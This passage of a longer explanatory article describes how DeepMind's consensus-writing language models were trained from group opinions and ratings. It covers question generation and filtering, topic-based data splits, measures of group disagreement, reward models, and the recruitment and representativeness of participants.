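# Building training data for consensus-writing language models from group deliberation and ratings

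## The task and the two studies that defined the method

A consensus statement is a short text meant to win the agreement of every member of a group, including those who began on opposite sides. Juries, treaty negotiators and citizens' assemblies have long written such texts by hand. Since 2022, researchers have also trained large language models to write them. To produce the training data, members of small groups write down their opinions on a contested question, then rate statements that a model has drafted from those opinions. The best-rated drafts become examples for further training.

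Two studies from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) defined the method. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built the first version in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Tessler, Bakker and colleagues extended it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler and colleagues trained it to act as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each party privately before proposing something that all of them might accept. They call a consensus statement a "group statement".

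### How a consensus statement differs from a summary

A summary and a consensus statement can look alike, since both are short, aim for balance, and draw on longer texts. Anyone who has read the source can check a summary against it, but a consensus statement is judged by whether the people whose opinions went into it will accept it, and no source text can settle that.

Bakker and colleagues distinguish their task even from opinion summarisation, which condenses, say, a hundred restaurant reviews into one. Researchers in that area ask third parties, not the reviewers, whether the summary makes sense in light of the reviews.

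In one example from the 2022 paper, three participants each wrote a paragraph on whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, saves little time, wastes fuel, wears rubber off tyres and kills people. The third was mostly content with the limits and liked the reductions around schools and parks. The model generated a statement, written as "we", that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

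One of the three participants wanted lower limits in general, and another wanted them lower in towns. A faithful summary would have reported both demands, but the statement includes neither. The model kept two of the second participant's reasons, fuel and pollution, but used them as reasons for a proposal for public education that none of the three had made. The statement is a poor summary, but it may still be a good consensus statement. The only way to find out is to ask the three participants, especially the one who wanted lower limits in general.

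Strangers can annotate summaries years after the event, but only the original group can say whether it accepts a consensus statement. Anyone building a dataset therefore needs the group's members to be there when the model finishes writing. In the sessions that Bakker and colleagues ran, participants spent 20 to 120 seconds on a waiting page while the model produced its drafts.

The meaning of "accept" is not fully settled. Bakker and colleagues define consensus as agreement among a large fraction of a group, which is looser than unanimity. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement that doesn't match their own view because they think it came from a fair process. A high score from a dissenter could therefore mean that the statement reflects their view or that they think it treats them fairly, and a single agreement scale cannot separate the two.

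Either way, the aim is a text that the group can use together. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a later system where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, contrasts this aim with that of Pol.is, a platform whose participants vote on one another's short statements. Pol.is shows where people disagree, whereas Habermolt and the Habermas Machine produce a single position for the group to act on.

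### The machine-learning terms

A pretrained language model starts out as a next-word predictor, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) puts it in its plain-language account of the Habermas Machine. There are two ways to get such a model to write consensus statements.

Prompting leaves the model unchanged and relies on the input text. Bakker and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes a citizens' jury tasked with finding consensus opinions, then gives the question and each citizen's opinion. The prompt ends where the jury's agreed view would begin, so the most likely continuation is a consensus statement. Few-shot prompting also includes worked examples in the prompt (three, in this case), while zero-shot prompting includes none.

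In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers pair each input, here a question and its opinions, with a target text. They then adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the target a more probable continuation of the input. After many such pairs, the model tends to write texts like the targets, even on new questions. The procedure does not compare better and worse texts, so the quality of the model's writing depends heavily on which targets the trainers choose.

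A reward model makes that comparison. In both studies it is a second language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its input is the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, meaning a statement that the writing model has proposed and the group has not yet judged. The number estimates how much a person with that opinion would agree with that candidate. The writing model takes all the opinions together, while the reward model takes them one at a time and so produces a separate score for each member of the group. The system can then use these scores to rerank, which means generating many candidates and keeping the one that the group is predicted to like best.

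Participants rate statements from 1 to 7 on two scales, agreement and quality. On the agreement scale, 1 means "strongly disagree", 4 "neutral" and 7 "strongly agree". The quality scale runs from "terrible quality" to "excellent quality", and the instructions ask participants to judge how clear, coherent and well justified the statement is, whatever they think of its conclusion. A well-argued statement that a participant disagrees with should therefore score high on quality and low on agreement. However, Bakker and colleagues mention the risk that people use quality as a proxy for agreement.

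### One pass through the loop

The 2022 procedure is the simpler of the two, and it runs as follows.

1. The researchers pick a question on which people are likely to differ. Each participant first rates a position statement, which is the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). These ratings show how divided the group is before any drafting starts.
2. Each participant writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words, without outside reading.
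3. The software puts the question and the opinions into a prompt, and the model writes candidates. On the first pass there is no trained model yet, so a prompted one does the job. On the next pass the fine-tuned model writes 16 candidates at a time and the reward model helps to choose which of them people see.
4. Participants read the candidates one by one and rate each for agreement and for quality.
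5. The researchers drop the ratings of participants who answered inconsistently, and keep the candidates with high average quality.
6. They fine-tune the writing model on the candidates they kept, and train the reward model on the agreement ratings.
7. They recruit new participants and begin again with the improved models.

Quality ratings determine which texts the writing model learns to imitate. Bakker and colleagues deliberately left agreement ratings out of that choice so that the writing model would keep producing candidates with a variety of stances, from which the reward model could choose for a particular group.

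Every target text in this loop is one that some version of the model wrote and people rated well. Bakker and colleagues liken the procedure to expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly samples from the current model, filters the samples for quality, and trains a new model on those that pass. They considered asking expert writers for demonstrations instead, but were wary because earlier work on summarisation had found that a model can learn to copy demonstrations, including weak ones, at the expense of the real objective. Without demonstrations, the loop can only select from what the model can already write at least occasionally, so if the first prompted model never produced an acceptable statement, there would be nothing to fine-tune on.

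### Why ordinary preference training does not fit

Most chat models owe their manners to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to score well on it. In its usual form the reward model gives each output s a single score r(s), and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

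P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The preference model has no term for who is choosing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explicitly states the underlying assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism. This assumption is harmless for some tasks. Bakker and colleagues note that when the task is to summarise a news article, the facts in the article provide a standard that everyone can share.

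Suppose four people compare a candidate that keeps the speed limits with one that lowers them, and split two against two. The best-fitting scores are equal, r(A) = r(B), just as they would be if all four had chosen at random. If the split is three to one, the model learns a modest preference for the majority's candidate and applies it to everybody, including the dissenter. A consensus writer needs to model disagreement among raters, but most RLHF methods in effect treat it as noise, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes.

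A common fix is to give each rater a "rationality" parameter, a number for how reliably that person's choices follow the shared scores. This helps with careless raters, but it does little for the participant who wants lower speed limits, because that person consistently disagrees with the shared scores.

The consensus studies add each member's opinion to the reward model's input, so that r(s) becomes r(s, opinion). The same candidate statement can then score high for one member and low for another, and a separate rule combines the members' scores into a single result for the group. The model's only information about each member is a short paragraph, which Tessler and colleagues report averaged 65 words in their experiments, plus a critique in later drafts. Two people who wrote the same paragraph for different reasons would therefore get the same predicted score.

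Personalisation, now a busy line of research, does not solve this problem, because a personalised assistant can give different people different answers, while a group that needs a joint text has to end up with one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the worry that alignment methods that account for diversity can still lose it at the last step, if they collapse several acceptable answers into a single target. A consensus writer does this by design. That seems defensible when a particular group has to endorse a particular text, but much less so if someone reuses the winning statement as the right answer for people who took no part in the deliberation.

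### The two studies side by side

Both studies started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model from 2022 that is small and dated by current standards. No part of the loop depends on Chinchilla, and Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 account that one could also build a Habermas Machine from prompted chatbots.

| | Bakker and colleagues | Tessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
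| Year | 2022 | 2024 |
| Writing model | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
| Reward model | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Chinchilla, 1.4 billion parameters |
| Group size | Four or five | Up to five |
| What participants do with candidates | Rate them | Rate and rank them |
| Critique round | None | One |
| Rounds of training | Two | Three |

The figure of three comes from *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the supplementary materials. The *Science* article mentions only "successive rounds".

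The 2022 system combined the reward model's scores into one number for the group, in the simplest case by averaging them. This assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Tessler and colleagues later questioned that assumption, partly because a participant could gain influence by exaggerating. The Habermas Machine instead uses only how each person ranks the candidates. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes the result as voting on two levels. The system samples 16 statements, predicts how each group member would rank them, and keeps the winner of that simulated election. It does this four times, and the members themselves then rank the four winners.

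The critique round follows that vote. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement, and the model drafts revised candidates from the critiques, the original opinions and the statement itself. The group rates and ranks the revisions, and each member then chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision. This round adds a second kind of training example to the dataset, because the writing model has to learn both to draft and to revise. In these examples, the input includes objections to an existing text as well as opinions on a question.

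## Choosing questions on which people disagree

When everyone in a group already holds the same view, a model can win their agreement by repeating it. Data from such groups would give the model little practice at settling disputes. The builders therefore need questions that divide small groups of ordinary people, and they need many of them so that the model doesn't just memorize a few debates.

### Generating the questions

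Bakker and colleagues first wrote 152 seed questions by hand, most of them in the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?". The questions asked, for example, whether to adopt blasphemy laws, stop MPs from having second jobs or ban short-haul flights within the UK. Chinchilla then wrote the rest. Each prompt described a friendly and safe computer system that generates debate questions, then listed ten random seed questions for the model to continue. The researchers kept a new question if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and was not already in the dataset. They repeated this until they had 3,500 questions.

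The generated questions never went back into the prompts as seeds. This limits drift, since one odd question cannot lead to more odd ones, but it also means 152 handwritten questions set the range of the whole dataset. The word "should" narrows that range further by making nearly every question a proposal for action. Such proposals are easy to restate as position statements, but the dataset leaves out disputes about what happened or who is to blame.

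Bakker and colleagues then read all 3,500 questions and removed 578, about one in six, leaving 2,922. The main text mentions only the removal of questions likely to elicit extremist views or discriminatory language, but the appendix lists seven reasons for removing questions.

### What the seven exclusions do to the data

Some questions were removed because they were nonsensical, used technical jargon or assumed something false, so people could not answer them properly. For example, a question might ask whether the government should cut the fee for seeing an NHS doctor, when there is no fee. One participant might write that the fee is too high and another that it doesn't exist, and they would seem to disagree even if they want the same thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this kind of disagreement noise, because it comes from mistakes and unclear tasks,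 and uses the word signal only for disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs. A reward model trained on the ratings cannot separate the two, so it helps to remove the noise at the start.

Bakker and colleagues also dropped questions that were for other countries or populations to decide, since all their participants lived in the UK. This keeps the opinions closer to what participants know about, and it ties the dataset to British politics. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes a similar filter, which kept 60 questions from a collection of cross-national survey questions. The filter removed, among others, questions whose answer depended on a country or government they did not name.

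Questions that were too specific or too broad for reasonable disagreement were also removed. When a question is very broad, each participant can end up answering a different one. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) first had language-model agents debate whole topics, such as gun violence, but switched to specific questions from a database of 710 because the discussions were ambiguous and lacked structure. People may cope with a vague prompt better than those agents did, but opinions that don't address the same proposal are still hard to reconcile in one statement.

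The last two exclusions protect the participants. Bakker and colleagues removed questions that proposed violence and questions they felt might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes. They were especially wary of discussions that could affect protected groups, and their list covers age, disability, race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage and pregnancy.

This caution is reasonable because the participants were strangers whose opinions went straight into a prompt, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that harmful opinions may lead the Habermas Machine to write a harmful statement. However, the filter probably also removes many of the questions on which people disagree most, including some about how society should treat people in the group. Participants could press a button to report harmful content. They pressed it nine times across training and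 evaluation, and each time they explained that it was a mistake. This is reassuring about the questions the researchers kept, such as those on speed limits and food taxes, but it doesn't show how participants would have responded to the questions they removed.

Researchers can vet questions carefully and still include some heated topics. Tessler and colleagues also screened their questions for the risk of offensive commentary, but their virtual citizens' assembly still discussed immigration and Brexit. They chose the assembly's nine questions from topics that participants in the training sessions had rated as highly important.

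Their question set was larger and their selection stricter. They wrote 175 seed questions, generated 10,000 more with Chinchilla, and reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to stimulate diverse discussion. About 5,500 distinct questions (55%) remained, compared with 83% in the earlier study. The training data for the writing model covers only 1,630 questions, discussed by 578 groups. Questions were evidently much easier to obtain than groups to discuss them, so a builder can discard any question that looks doubtful and still have enough.

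### Splitting the questions by topic

The generation step seems to have rejected only exact repeats, and the dataset contains many near-repeats, such as "Should the sale of cigarettes be banned?" and "Should we ban the sale of tobacco products altogether?" If the researchers had divided the questions at random, the first might have gone into the training set and the second into the test set. The model could then have reused a compromise it had learned from the first, and this leakage of information from the training data would have made the test overstate how well the model handles new disputes.

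To prevent it, Bakker and colleagues held out whole topics. They first deleted phrases such as "should we" and "the UK", which don't indicate a question's topic. A sentence encoder then turned each question into a list of 512 numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings. Finally, the standard k-means algorithm grouped the questions into clusters, such as one of 25 questions on food taxes.

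The paper is inconsistent about the number of clusters. The main text gives 110, while the appendix gives 125 and explains that a measure of how well the clusters separate levelled off there. Setting aside the 14 topics held out for testing would leave 111, so that doesn't account for the difference either. The sizes of the sets are not in doubt:

| Set | Questions | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,320 | Familiar |
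| Familiar-topic test | 300 | Same clusters as the training set, different questions |
| New-topic test | 302 | 14 clusters absent from training |

The researchers made 1,000 random splits of this kind and kept the one in which the topics were about equally spread out on both sides, so that the new-topic test would not be unusually narrow or scattered. They used the two test sets to check how much the model relies on having seen a topic before. It did about as well against its baselines on new topics as on familiar ones.

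Splitting by topic only guards against leakage from fine-tuning, since Chinchilla's pretraining data presumably already included plenty about smoking. The clusters are also loose. The vaccination cluster includes a question on whether the government should be responsible for public health, which would fit equally well under smoking or junk food. Tessler and colleagues used the same approach, with 105 clusters and 12 held-out topics.

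### Measuring how divided a group is

Human reviewers can only guess which questions will divide people. To find out, Bakker and colleagues used the ratings of the position statement. They counted a rating of 5, 6 or 7 as for the statement and a rating of 1, 2 or 3 as against, and dropped the neutral 4s. The group agreement score is the absolute gap between the two shares:

group agreement = |for − against| / (for + against)

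A group that splits four against one scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one that splits three against two scores 0.2. An even split scores 0. A unanimous group scores 1, whether its members all support the statement or all oppose it. Any score below 1 means the group has at least one member on each side, so the question counts as divisive for that group.

The paper's formula, (1/2 − for / (for + against)) × 2, lacks the absolute value. It gives −0.6 when four people are in favour and one is against, and −1 when a group unanimously supports the statement. Code that uses this formula and counts every score below 1 as divisive will label those unanimous groups as divided.

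Even when computed correctly, the score is crude. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 classify a question as divisive, while 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5 do not, though the spread is the same. The score also depends on who happens to be in the group. Tessler and colleagues had 578 groups and 1,630 questions, and each group normally discussed three, so there was about one group per question. With so few ratings, it is hard to tell whether a question splits the public or the group just happened to include one dissenter or one person who clicked carelessly.

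Asking people to choose between pairs of options would not fully solve this. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons cannot separate structured disagreement from noise. If half the voters rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. The difference only appears when people rank all three together, because B never comes first in the divided population but comes first a third of the time in the random one. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked several candidate statements at once, so that data can reveal camps, though only in people's views of those statements.

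### How often the groups disagreed

In the evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, 50.6% of rounds on familiar topics were divisive, compared with 37.1% on new topics. The paper's main text gives the figure as approximately 50%, which is accurate only for familiar topics.

Part of the difference comes from group size. The familiar-topic groups had five members and the new-topic groups had four, and a smaller group is less likely to include a dissenter. If each participant had an 87% chance of taking the more popular side, about half of all groups of five would be divided, but only about 43% of groups of four. The remaining difference of about six points could be due to the topics or to chance.

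Tessler and colleagues report initial disagreement in 803 of 1,047 rounds, or about 77%, but the two studies may define disagreement differently. In a chart in the *Science* article, a five-person group with four members in favour and none against scores 80%, so the neutral member counts in the total. Under the 2022 definition, that group would be unanimous. If Tessler and colleagues treated such groups as disagreeing, their 77% is somewhat inflated by comparison. This can't explain the whole gap, because only about 5% of the ratings in the 2022 study were neutral. Even counting every group with a neutral member as divided would raise that study's figure from 50.6% to roughly 62%.

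The rest of the gap may come from the stricter choice of questions or from the participants. Bakker and colleagues suspected that their sample was rather homogeneous, which would have produced agreement before the model wrote anything.

### What undivisive questions can and cannot teach

Across these three figures, between 23% and 63% of rounds had nobody on the opposing side. Those rounds can still help train the writing model, because people who agree on an answer often disagree about the conditions. When one group in the 2022 study discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, four of its five members were broadly in favour and the fifth was opposed. Of the four, one made support depend on the budget, another wanted recipients to be in full employment and earning above a minimum level, a third wanted to exclude people on benefits, and a fourth supported subsidies as long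 as wages stayed low compared with house prices. Writing a paragraph that just these four would sign takes some skill. Participants can also judge whether a statement is clear and well argued even when the question doesn't divide them.

The reward model learns less from questions on which people agree. It is meant to learn how a person's agreement with an answer depends on their opinion, but when five people want the same thing, it can predict their ratings well without using what each of them wrote. It would learn which answer is popular, and would then predict ratings poorly for a dissenter in another group.

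A related failure occurs when people disagree but the texts they rate are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. The answers that language models wrote by default varied much less, and standard training methods could not learn people's different preferences from them. The reward model therefore needs candidates that take different stances as well as a contested question.

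*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends filtering generic content out of preference data or using it only for basic quality checks. A similar approach would make sense here. Undivisive rounds could go mainly to the writing model, and divisive ones could be given more weight in training the reward model. Bakker and colleagues describe no such separation in their training data, but in part of their evaluation they used only divisive rounds to measure how often a candidate gained the whole group's agreement. On the other rounds, a model could have gained it by restating what everyone already thought.

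### Newer ways to find contested questions

Builders no longer have to start from handwritten seed questions. Tessler and colleagues have published their questions along with the ratings, and existing polls are another source. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses 65 proposals on 12 topics from four large Deliberative Polls in the United States, in which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab measured people's opinions before and after small-group discussion. Researchers who use these proposals know how opinion was divided on each one before they recruit anyone. But 65 proposals are better suited to testing a model than to training one on the scale of the DeepMind studies.

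Another option is to let a language model predict what will divide people. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) prompts a model for yes-or-no questions with moderate polarisation. The prompt rules out one-sided topics, such as whether murder is wrong, and extremely polarising ones, such as whether Adolf Hitler is a good person. But the Hitler question is offensive rather than divisive, since hardly anyone would say yes. A filter that confuses the two can remove real disputes as well as questions that are merely shocking. Bakker and colleagues ran a similar risk when they removed questions they felt might provoke extremist views.

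*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses GPT-5 to predict which news stories are likely to cause controversy. For a dataset of moral judgments, it measures disagreement from real verdicts, keeping cases with more than 20 participants whose stances were well spread.

Measuring disagreement seems safer than judging it from a question's wording, which can be a poor guide. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) classes the question of what makes a protest appropriate as controversial and the question of what makes one inappropriate as consensual. About 300 people answered each question. A reviewer comparing the two would probably have expected similar levels of disagreement.

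An inexpensive precaution would be to have a few dozen people rate the position statements before any group meets. If 30% of the population takes the minority side, about 83% of randomly formed groups of five will contain both views. If only 10% does, the figure falls to 41%, and the members of the remaining groups will already agree on the main question.

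## Recruiting participants and deciding who rates

Developers who need human judgments of a text usually hire outside raters with no stake in it. In both consensus studies, the raters are the people whose opinions the model has just used. This makes data collection harder, because nobody can replace a participant who leaves. Whether using participants justifies the extra difficulty depends on what each kind of rater can judge.

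### What participants and outsiders can judge

Participants know whether they accept a statement, and Bakker and colleagues measured how much their acceptance depends on whether the model saw their opinion. In part of the evaluation, they gave the model only three or four of a group's five opinions, without the participants' knowledge. Participants whose opinions were left out rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than those whose opinions were included. Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

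An outsider is in much the same position as a participant whose opinion the model never saw. Their agreement with a statement is a poor guide to the group's, but their rating of its quality may be just as useful as a participant's. A builder could therefore use outsiders' quality ratings to select the fine-tuning examples. That would shorten the sessions and might reduce the risk that raters mark down a well-written statement because they dislike its conclusion, though outsiders have political opinions too.

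Outsiders could also read a participant's opinion and guess whether that person would agree with a consensus statement. Research on emotions suggests that they would often guess wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users in the United States to label the emotions in their own posts, then asked outsiders to label the same posts. They scored the outsiders with F1, which equals 1 when someone picks all of the author's labels and no others. Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Language models did somewhat better, at 0.40.

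*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports similarly low agreement between people's own emotion labels and those of outside annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In some mismatches, a person reported annoyance but the annotators labeled the message neutral. The same mistake in a consensus dataset would record a dissenter as having no objection. However, choosing among 28 emotion labels is probably harder than guessing a rating from 1 to 7, and people writing an opinion for a deliberation are trying to make their view clear.

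Participants are less able to judge whether a statement is fair to the others. In the 2022 study, the rating page showed the question, the participant's own opinion and the candidate statement, but not the others' opinions. In the speed-limit example, no participant could have known that nobody in the group had proposed public education. An outside judge who reads all the opinions can notice an invented proposal or a missing objection.

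It is unclear how reliably outside judges notice whether a statement includes the minority view. Tessler and colleagues had 155 of them compare the Habermas Machine's statements with those by human mediators. The judges saw differences in clarity, but there was no statistically detectable difference in their judgments of whether the statements included the minority view. Perhaps there was no difference, or perhaps outsiders find it hard to tell whether a minority would recognise its view in a statement.

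*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a design between the two. For each of ten questions, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States to write opinions, and language models summarised subsets of these. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary of the earlier ones on criteria including how well it represented their view. Nobody had to wait for anyone else, and each rating is still paired with the rater's opinion, as training a reward model requires.

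Bakker and colleagues' reward model learned partly from ratings of this kind. During training, each group rated six candidates: two that the model had written from five opinions, two from four and two from three. In a group of five, each participant's opinion was therefore missing from about one candidate in five, on average. People outside the group who first write their own opinion could probably supply much of the reward model's training data, but only the group's members can say whether they accept a statement.

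### How the studies recruited their groups

Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 UK residents through an online crowdsourcing platform and sorted them into 746 groups. Of these, 1,524 people supplied training data and the other 1,687 took part in evaluations. Each participant read the instructions and took a short multiple-choice comprehension test, which gave the correct answer after each question. The researchers excluded nobody for a poor result. Participants then waited in an online lobby until there were enough for a group of four or five.

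The researchers usually ran about 20 groups in parallel, with around 100 people online at once. Each session took 45 minutes to an hour and covered four questions.

Tessler and colleagues also relied mostly on a crowdsourcing platform. They collected their data between January and August 2023. They report 2,473 people in the training data in their *Science* article but 2,110 in their 2026 account, which does not explain the difference.

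The groups were small partly because Chinchilla's prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. Newer models don't have that limit. Tessler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a thousand opinions at once. Small groups still have an advantage for training data because each group provides separate examples for the writing model, and a thousand people make 200 groups of five but only 50 groups of twenty. However, a model trained on only five opinions at a time may not cope well with a hundred. In their 2026 account, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could lead to short, bland statements.

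Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session because they wanted to train and evaluate on diverse opinions. If the same people had returned each week, the reward model would have been trained on the same outlooks and writing styles repeatedly. Using new people also makes the evaluation stricter, because it tests the model on people whose opinions weren't in its training data. Regular participants might also learn how the model responds to what they write and be tempted to exaggerate, but people who take part once have little chance to do so.

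Because participants take part only once, every rater is a beginner. The researchers have to explain the task again at each session, and nobody gets better at separating quality from agreement or at using the scale consistently. About a third of the participants in the 2022 study failed a later check on the consistency of their ratings. Practice might have helped some of them, though others may not have been paying attention. A group of five people answering four questions each provides 20 opinions and does not return, so a large dataset needs a platform with thousands of willing residents of the right country.

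Tessler and colleagues had the same participants attend three weekly sessions of their virtual citizens' assembly, rather than a one-off session. These participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups did, so repeated attendance did no obvious harm. The assembly's members also came from a different source, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attending repeatedly. It still suggests a compromise in which people return for a few training sessions, with new questions each time, while the evaluations use only newcomers.

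### Whether the participants resemble the public

Crowdsourcing platforms attract people who have spare time, are comfortable online and want to earn money from small tasks. Bakker and colleagues warn that their statements may reflect the views of the people they sampled. They suspected the sample was too homogeneous because their model's advantage over the others was greatest at the top of the agreement scale. If most people in a group already agree with an ordinary statement, a better one can only move them from "agree" to "strongly agree".

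A group's homogeneity affects absolute agreement figures more than comparisons between models. When two models write for the same group, both benefit from its homogeneity, so comparing them is still fairly informative. In the 2022 study, 40.8% of the divisive rounds produced a candidate that every member at least somewhat agreed with, but that share could well be lower in a more divided group.

A skewed sample can also distort the reward model, whose predictions serve as the votes in the Habermas Machine's simulated election. Tessler and colleagues (2026) compare an inaccurate prediction to a confusing ballot. If the model's predictions are wrong for people from underrepresented groups, or for people who don't write in standard English, those people's votes count for less than they should, even though the rule for adding up the votes treats everyone equally.

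Tessler and colleagues checked their results with a more representative sample. They worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit experienced in running citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people for a virtual citizens' assembly. They used randomised stratified sampling, which draws people at random within categories so that the group matches the population. The categories were age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status (the article's summary of methods lists income instead of socioeconomic status). As in the crowdsourced groups, endorsement was high and members moved closer together on the issues.

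Of the 5,734 participants in the Habermas Machine study, only the 200 in the assembly (about 3.5%) were a representative sample. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, incorrectly describes all 5,734 as representative.

For the crowdsourced participants, Tessler and colleagues used propensity weighting, which estimates how likely people with given characteristics are to end up in the sample and gives more weight to those who are less likely to. If over-65s made up 5% of a sample but 20% of the adult population, each of their ratings would count four times as much as it otherwise would. In their 2026 account, Tessler and colleagues report that the training sample did have too few people over 65 but was otherwise reasonably representative. The weighted results were similar to the unweighted ones.

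Weighting is reliable only if older people who use a crowdsourcing site think like older people who don't. It also cannot change who was in each group. If a group has one older member and four younger ones, giving the older member's ratings more weight does not show what the model would have written for a group with three older members.

The assembly avoids that problem, since its groups came from a representative pool. It shows that a system trained mostly on crowdworkers can work about as well for a cross-section of UK residents. But the researchers tested a finished system and did not retrain it on a representative sample. To find out whether such training would produce better statements, they would have needed to train a second model and have the same groups rate both. Two hundred people are also too few to check the model's accuracy for small minorities, since a group making up 5% of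 the population would have about ten members in the assembly. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 account that confirming the result across subgroups would take targeted evaluations.

None of the categories was political, so an assembly can match the country on age and region and still have too few supporters of one side on Brexit, which was among its topics. The categories also don't cover willingness to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, with AI sceptics the most reluctant. Stratifying by demographics won't fix this if sceptics stay away in every demographic category. A recruiter could ask about attitudes to AI at sign-up and stratify by the answers too, but that only helps if some sceptics sign up.

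Both studies took place entirely in the UK. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no reason to think their findings depended on the UK context, which is a reasonable guess, but they had not tested it. *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), the GovLab's report of a talk by Tessler and Bakker, lists performance across cultures as an open question.

### How the choice of raters changes a model

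The most direct recent evidence comes from a different task, rating chatbot responses to prompts about gender. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and for models trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The differences were 3 to 5 percentage points and held across seven base models.

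A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the final scoring, so "higher emotional awareness" means a higher score from that model. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. They may have been satisfied with responses that GPT-4o-mini would score low. If so, the gap reflects a difference in taste rather than worse feedback from one group.

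How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and only 0.039 when they kept just the responses on which all raters agreed. That last reduction may be smaller partly because there was less data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about recruiting a varied group and then training only on what its members agreed about.

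Other work suggests that demographics matter less. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and different demographic groups favoured actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios, but the result is evidence against needing a separate model for each group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) notes that an earlier model, fine-tuned to predict individual ratings, did no better when given descriptions of the raters' demographics. Ali and colleagues likewise found only modest agreement within each of their groups.

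All this supports the consensus studies' choice to give the reward model each person's written opinion and not their age or ethnicity. It also means that a demographically balanced sample may still have too few dissenters. Builders could ask recruits to rate the position statements at sign-up and then spread the minority across the groups, but the gain would be modest. If ten people in a batch of 100 hold the minority view, sorting can place one in each of ten of the 20 groups, while random assignment would put at least one in about eight. To do much better, builders would have to recruit extra people from the minority side, which would make the training groups more divided than the public.

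A varied set of raters cannot make up for candidate responses that are all alike. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in PRISM, a preference dataset with demographically balanced raters, where the responses rarely differed on traditional and secular values.

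## How the group deliberates: private opinions, critiques and open discussion

In both studies, the members of a group never meet. Each person writes to the model from a separate computer and reads its replies, so almost everything they learn about one another's views comes from the model's statements. The data therefore records how people react to a text when they haven't heard anyone argue for it. Critics say this isn't deliberation at all, and some newer experiments let the members talk to one another.

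### A session from start to finish

In Bakker and colleagues' sessions, participants saw the question once enough people had joined the lobby to form a group. They had five minutes to type an opinion, with the remaining time shown at the top of the page. The instructions were to write 3 to 10 sentences giving a view and some justification, though the software accepted as few as 10 words. People with no strong opinion could say so and add any related views they had.

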